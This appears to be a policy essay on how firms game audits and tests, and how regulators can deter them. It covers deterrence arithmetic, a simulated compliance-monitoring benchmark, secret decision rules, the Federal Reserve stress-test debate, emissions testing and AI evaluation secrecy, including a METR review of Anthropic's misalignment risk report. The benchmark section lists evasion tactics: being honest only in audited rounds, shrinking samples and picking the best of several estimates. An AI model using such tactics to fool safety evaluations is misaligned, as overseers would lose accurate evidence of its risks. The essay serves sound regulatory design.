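chance of detection × loss if caught ≥ gain from gaming

The gain from gaming is what the agent saves by faking a result instead of earning it. If the agent is caught, its losses include the approval and any penalty.

The example is a loan applicant who needs one more point to qualify. Approval is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −1, so a caught applicant ends up 2 worse off than an approved one. The table adds the expected loss from getting caught to the cost of each way of getting the point.

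| Way to get the point | Cost without audits | Total at 5% detection | Total at 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn a credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Earn more income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Inflate reported income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Misreport assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The applicant lies about assets when the chance of detection is 5 per cent but earns the credential when it is 40 per cent, even though the scoring rule and what honest work requires stay the same. Better checks might therefore make a heavily gamed test reliable, so a regulator can't conclude from the gaming alone that the test is useless.

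Detection of 40 per cent is also more than the lender needs. Misreporting assets saves 0.4, so a 20 per cent chance of losing 2 is enough to stop it, and 15 per cent is enough for income. But the lender has to check both. If it raises detection to 20 per cent for assets and leaves it at 5 per cent for income, the applicant will inflate their income for a total of 0.4.

Audits are hard to plan when the regulator can carry out only a fixed number of them. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti proved that choosing which loopholes to check under this cap is NP-hard if different agents can use different, overlapping sets of loopholes. The EU's AI Office, whose evaluation unit has 36 staff, faces such a cap.

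Audits don't always lead to improvement. An applicant who could no longer lie would give up on the loan if the credential and the extra income each cost 1.2, which is more than the loan is worth. This may be a good outcome for a safety regulator, because a developer that can't afford to make its model safe stays out of the market.

### Why more auditing can do harm

Audits sometimes wrongly accuse safe developers. Suppose that half of all developers are safe and the rest can pass only by faking a result. Faking reduces a developer's payoff by 0.2, passing is again worth 1, and getting caught is worth −1. Whatever the detection rate, a safe developer's chance of being wrongly accused is a tenth of a faker's chance of being caught.

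When the regulator detects 39 per cent of fakes, faking is still slightly worthwhile, and the regulator judges 68 per cent of developers correctly. At 40 per cent detection, unsafe developers stop applying, and the regulator judges 98 per cent correctly. If it audits enough to catch every fake, that figure falls to 95 per cent, because the additional audits deter nobody else and produce more false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti proved that the best level of auditing in this kind of model is the lowest one that stops gaming.

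That level is harder to find when companies have different amounts to lose. A single audit rate deters those with the most to lose first, and catching the last few may cost more than it is worth. An audit programme hasn't necessarily failed if some gaming remains. A regulator that doesn't know how much companies gain from gaming also has to learn the right rate by trying different ones. With one kind of claim to check, the average loss from wrong rates can shrink as slowly as the inverse cube root of the number of rounds, so halving it can take eight times as many rounds.

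A regulator could save money by auditing rarely and punishing severely, because behaviour depends only on the chance of detection multiplied by the loss. A 10 per cent chance of losing 8 deters as well as a 40 per cent chance of losing 2. But an honest company that the audit wrongly accuses also loses 8. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that the harm of a false accusation grows faster than the penalty. Under that assumption, an auditor that ignores this harm prefers the severest penalty available, while one that considers everyone's welfare audits more and punishes less. If gaming becomes more profitable, the welfare-minded auditor should detect more of it and keep the penalty the same.

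Legal limits on fines also mean that regulators must detect gaming more often to deter it. Under the 3 per cent limit, the EU can fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion at most €600 million. If gaming saves that developer €150 million and the fine is all it stands to lose, the AI Office needs at least a one in four chance of detecting the gaming to deter it. The threat of losing access to the European market would be a bigger deterrent, but a less believable one if many businesses depend on the model.

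### Twelve rounds of monitoring

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's agents respond to one announced audit policy. In *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, Florian Burnat and Brittany Davidson simulated a company that reports a percentage, such as the share of cases it handles correctly, to a regulator every six months for six years. When the regulator audits a round, it learns the true percentage and flags the report if the gap between the reported and true figures is too large to be chance.

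The company uses one of five reporting strategies. It can report the rate from two rounds ago, add 5 points every time, or make five estimates and report the best. It can add 5 points only in rounds the regulator will not audit. It can also add 5 points while cutting the number of cases behind the report from 1,000 to 100, which it does whenever the true rate is below 40 per cent.

The table shows how many rounds passed, on average, before the regulator flagged three of these strategies under each of the five audit policies.

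| Audit policy | Adds 5 points every round | Adds 5 points in unaudited rounds | Adds 5 points and cuts the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit in 12 rounds | 5 | Never | Never |
| Every third round | 2 | Never | Never |
| Four random rounds, announced in advance | 1.3 | Never | Never |
| Every third round, with a minimum of 500 cases | 2 | Never | 2 |
| Every fourth round, then every round after a suspicious gap | 4 | Never | Never |

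The second column shows the simpler way to avoid being caught: being honest whenever the regulator is checking. Air pollution in the United States was similarly lower when monitors with a public schedule were due to run. Auditing more after a suspicious gap doesn't help, because the regulator never sees such a gap.

The last column shows how a company can avoid being flagged by reporting few cases. When the true rate is about half, chance alone could explain a gap of 3 percentage points in a report based on 1,000 cases, but almost 10 points in one based on 100. The regulator can therefore detect an exaggeration of 5 points in the larger sample but not in the smaller one. Under the suspicious-gap policy, the regulator responded by auditing more often, but each new report had just as few cases, so it still could not flag the exaggeration. Requiring a minimum sample solved the problem, though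 it would also penalise a company that really had few cases. AI developers could do the same by reporting a safety test with 100 questions instead of 1,000.

Picking the best of five estimates raised the reported rate by 4.5 points, close to the 4.7 points predicted by the formula for the best of several noisy scores. A regulator that audited every third round took 2.7 rounds on average to detect this. Reporting old figures took 6.4 rounds to detect, but gained the company nothing on average because the true rate was as likely to rise as to fall.

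Random audits failed in the table because the company knew the dates. When Burnat and Davidson kept the dates private, a company that exaggerated every time was caught after 1.3 rounds on average. A company that tried to guess the four audit dates and was honest on those was caught after 2.1 rounds. Both were caught in all 30 runs, as expected, since even the second company escapes only if it guesses all four dates correctly, a chance of 1 in 495.

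The regulator can still announce that it will audit four rounds in 12, as long as it keeps the dates secret. A careful company could exaggerate in just one round and have a two-in-three chance of not being caught. Under Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's condition, the loss if caught would have to be at least three times the gain to deter this.

The simulation provides a quick way to check whether a proposed audit policy has an obvious weakness, but it can't show which strategies real companies would choose. Its data are synthetic, it gives neither side any payoffs, and it doesn't compute an equilibrium. Burnat and Davidson chose an exaggeration of 5 points because it falls between the two margins of error. The simulated company keeps exaggerating after the regulator flags it because being flagged has no consequences.

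### What secrecy costs honest developers

A regulator could go further and hide the rule itself. Hardt and colleagues warned in their original paper that outsiders can often work out a secret rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) cites a German campaign that collected people's credit records to reverse-engineer the country's secret SCHUFA score. The paper analyzes what happens when people respond to an imperfect guess of the rule.

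They call the resulting increase in the decision-maker's error rate the price of opacity. It can be large even if developers guess the rule closely. Suppose, as before, that developers will add up to five points to reach a pass mark, that those with true scores of 70 or more are safe, and that the regulator has correctly set the mark at 75. If the mark is secret and developers believe it is 74, those who need to raise their scores stop at 74 and fail. Because of this one-point mistake, every safe developer with a true score below 75 fails. That is a sixth of all safe developers if their scores are spread evenly from 70 to 100. If developers believe the mark is 76, the only safe ones who fail are those between 70 and 71, who don't try to raise their scores because they think the mark is out of reach.

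Secrecy can also reduce errors when the rule is flawed. Under a public mark of 72, unsafe developers with true scores from 67 to 70 pass. If the mark of 72 is secret and developers believe it is 71, everyone with a true score below 72 fails, including safe developers between 70 and 72. This group is smaller than the group of unsafe developers who would have passed, so a regulator worried about catastrophes would prefer the secret mark. Publishing a mark of 75 would be better still, because all safe developers would pass and all unsafe ones would fail.

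In an experiment with loan data, Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy did more harm to people with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes similar research, in which groups get unequal results when each sees only the scores of people like themselves. A large AI company with former officials on its staff would probably guess a secret rule better than a start-up would.

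Another problem with repeated rounds is that people may respond to rules no longer in force. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study agents who see only past rules and respond to an average of them, much as students look at last year's admission cut-offs. In some cases, hiding the current rule multiplies the decision-maker's worst-case number of mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how slowly agents forget old rules. If γ is 0.9, that is a factor of about ten. The extra mistakes come from changing a rule that people cannot see. A decision-maker that had already found a perfect rule and kept it would make no mistakes in this model, whether or not it published the rule.

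### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

The longest-running official argument about secret tests concerns American banks. Every year the Federal Reserve estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession, and uses the estimate to set how much capital the bank must hold. Governor Michael Barr recounted in a speech on the Federal Reserve's website (2025) that it had published the scenario, the basic method and each bank's results since the first test, which followed the 2008 financial crisis. It did not fully disclose the models it used to estimate losses under the scenario.

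Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, explained in 2016 why the Fed kept its bank stress-test models secret. "Full disclosure would permit firms to game the system," he said, by choosing investments whose risks the models missed. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) quotes him and adds that banks complained about the secrecy. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* argued in 2016 that banks would try to forecast the scenarios and reverse-engineer the models despite the secrecy.

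Leitner and Williams (2023) found in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* that banks game the regulator's model if it is revealed, but may avoid socially valuable investments if it is kept secret, because they fear failing the test. The regulator can fix the second problem by making the test easier, but some disclosure may still be better if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if a capital shortage would do little damage. Similarly, AI developers who don't know which answers would fail a secret test might train a model to refuse legitimate questions about biology.

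The Federal Reserve began to change course in December 2024, when it promised to seek public comment on all its loss and revenue models. Banking groups sued it that month for more say in the process. Governor Michelle Bowman, who oversees bank supervision, said she was disappointed that it had taken a lawsuit to make the Board act. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that she criticised the programme's limited transparency, large year-to-year swings and lack of a meaningful way to appeal. Waller (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, argued that comments would also improve the models.

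Barr cast the only vote against the proposals in October 2025. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he predicted that the test would become too optimistic, partly because the Board would choose more lenient models and partly because banks would game them. He also thought that having to consult on every model would make the test rigid. According to American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks*, he cited the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which became formulaic and missed their growing risks before the crisis. This is a warning about slow revision as much as about disclosure, since a regulator could publish its models and still update them quickly if the law allowed it.

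Consultation delayed the update of banks' capital requirements. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept the existing requirements until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments. Barr dissented again and called the existing requirements outdated in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026).

That June, the largest banks' combined capital fell less in the test than in any year since a reform in 2020, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026). This may not be the gaming that Barr predicted, even though the banks had been able to read a draft of the scenario since October. The result could not change their capital requirements, so they had little reason to game it, and scenarios differ from year to year. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress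 Tests* reports that Governor Lisa Cook had similarly said that publishing scenarios early could lead banks to adjust their balance sheets, but that the freeze limited that risk this time.

Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* reports that the Board adopted the changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. The Board will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models, and from 2028 it will average each bank's results over two years. According to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the Board expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

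Smaller swings help banks plan, but Senator Elizabeth Warren had objected to that goal the year before. "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," she said, according to Banking Dive. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, would stop using the test to set banks' capital requirements and keep it as a flexible way to find weaknesses. Banks would then have less reason to game the test, but the regulator would need another basis for its capital rules.

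Nobody yet knows whether Barr is right about gaming. The best evidence will come once test results affect capital again. He will have been right if banks then move towards investments for which the published models predict low losses, and those investments later lose more than predicted. For now, the case against full disclosure rests on banks' incentives and their record of underestimating risk in their own models.

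### Publishing the rule and hiding the questions

An AI regulator can avoid part of this dilemma because its tests consist of separate questions. It can publish what it tests, the pass mark and how often it audits, while keeping the questions and audit dates private. Developers then know how safe a model must be but can't train it on the exact questions. Bank regulators have less of this option, because a published loss model already shows banks which investments look safe.

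To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, an evaluator has to send the secret questions there. Unless the evaluator can run the model elsewhere or prevent the developer from keeping the questions, it should treat each question as disclosed after its first use. A regulator therefore needs a steady supply of new questions and a way to show that each batch is about as hard as the last.

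Several existing checks withhold some information from the firm or take place where it has less control. The table compares them with the stress test.

| Check | Who chooses the test | Who sees it first | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve stress test | The Federal Reserve, after public comment | Banks and the public | A higher capital requirement |
| EU road test for nitrogen oxides | The law sets the conditions, and the carmaker's test team plans the drive | The carmaker | The model cannot go on sale |
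| EU on-board fuel monitors | Drivers, through ordinary use | The carmaker, which collects much of the data | No direct penalty |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Epoch AI | OpenAI, for 28 of the 48 original private problems | Less prestige |
| METR's review of Anthropic | Anthropic wrote the report that METR reviewed | Anthropic | Public criticism |
| US pre-release testing | The government | Unknown outside the framework | Possibly a delayed or limited release |

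Road tests came into European law in September 2017, two years after portable equipment helped expose Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A new car must now keep its nitrogen oxides within a limit on public roads as well as in the laboratory. The carmaker knows the permitted range of speeds and temperatures but can't control the traffic, so software that recognises a fixed driving cycle is much less useful. At first, the EU let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. The road test sets no limit for carbon dioxide, so it did not close the gap between fuel use in the laboratory and on the road.

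On-board monitors measure that gap more completely, because they record ordinary driving and there is no separate test for the car to recognise. But a carmaker pays fines based on the laboratory figure, whatever the monitors show. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's terms, detection is almost certain, but a carmaker loses almost nothing if caught. The EU can still use the monitors' data to correct its test, as long as carmakers don't expect that data to determine their next target.

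The nearest equivalent for AI would be to examine a random sample of a model's real conversations and tasks. Developers hold those records, and users have good reason to object to officials reading them. An independent auditor could draw the sample and report only the rate of serious failures, but would need access that few outsiders have now.

With private benchmarks, it matters who sees the questions first. Epoch AI could check FrontierMath for unfair preparation only because it had withheld some of the problems from OpenAI. Tests whose questions are renewed, such as OpenAI's test of recent software flaws and Epoch's set of unsolved Erdős problems, offer similar protection. However, no one running these tests has legal authority, and sometimes the developer runs the test itself.

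Outside reviewers can also find that a developer's evidence is incomplete. On 20 October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

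METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong reason to give reviewers confidential access, and Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing a review that embarrassed it. But METR was not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed, and it has no power to order changes or impose a fine.

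The American government has more power and discloses much less. Lawfare reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. It also reports that OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer therefore has a lot to lose from displeasing officials, but the details of the government's testing framework were still secret in November.

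There may be good reasons to hide test questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons, since they could help attackers as well as developers. Those reasons don't apply to the procedure for deciding whether a model passes. Safe developers who don't know the standard may fail or hold back useful abilities, as in the research on hidden rules. If only the public doesn't know it, outsiders can't check whether officials apply it equally to every company. The government could publish the standard and the consequences of failing it without revealing the questions.
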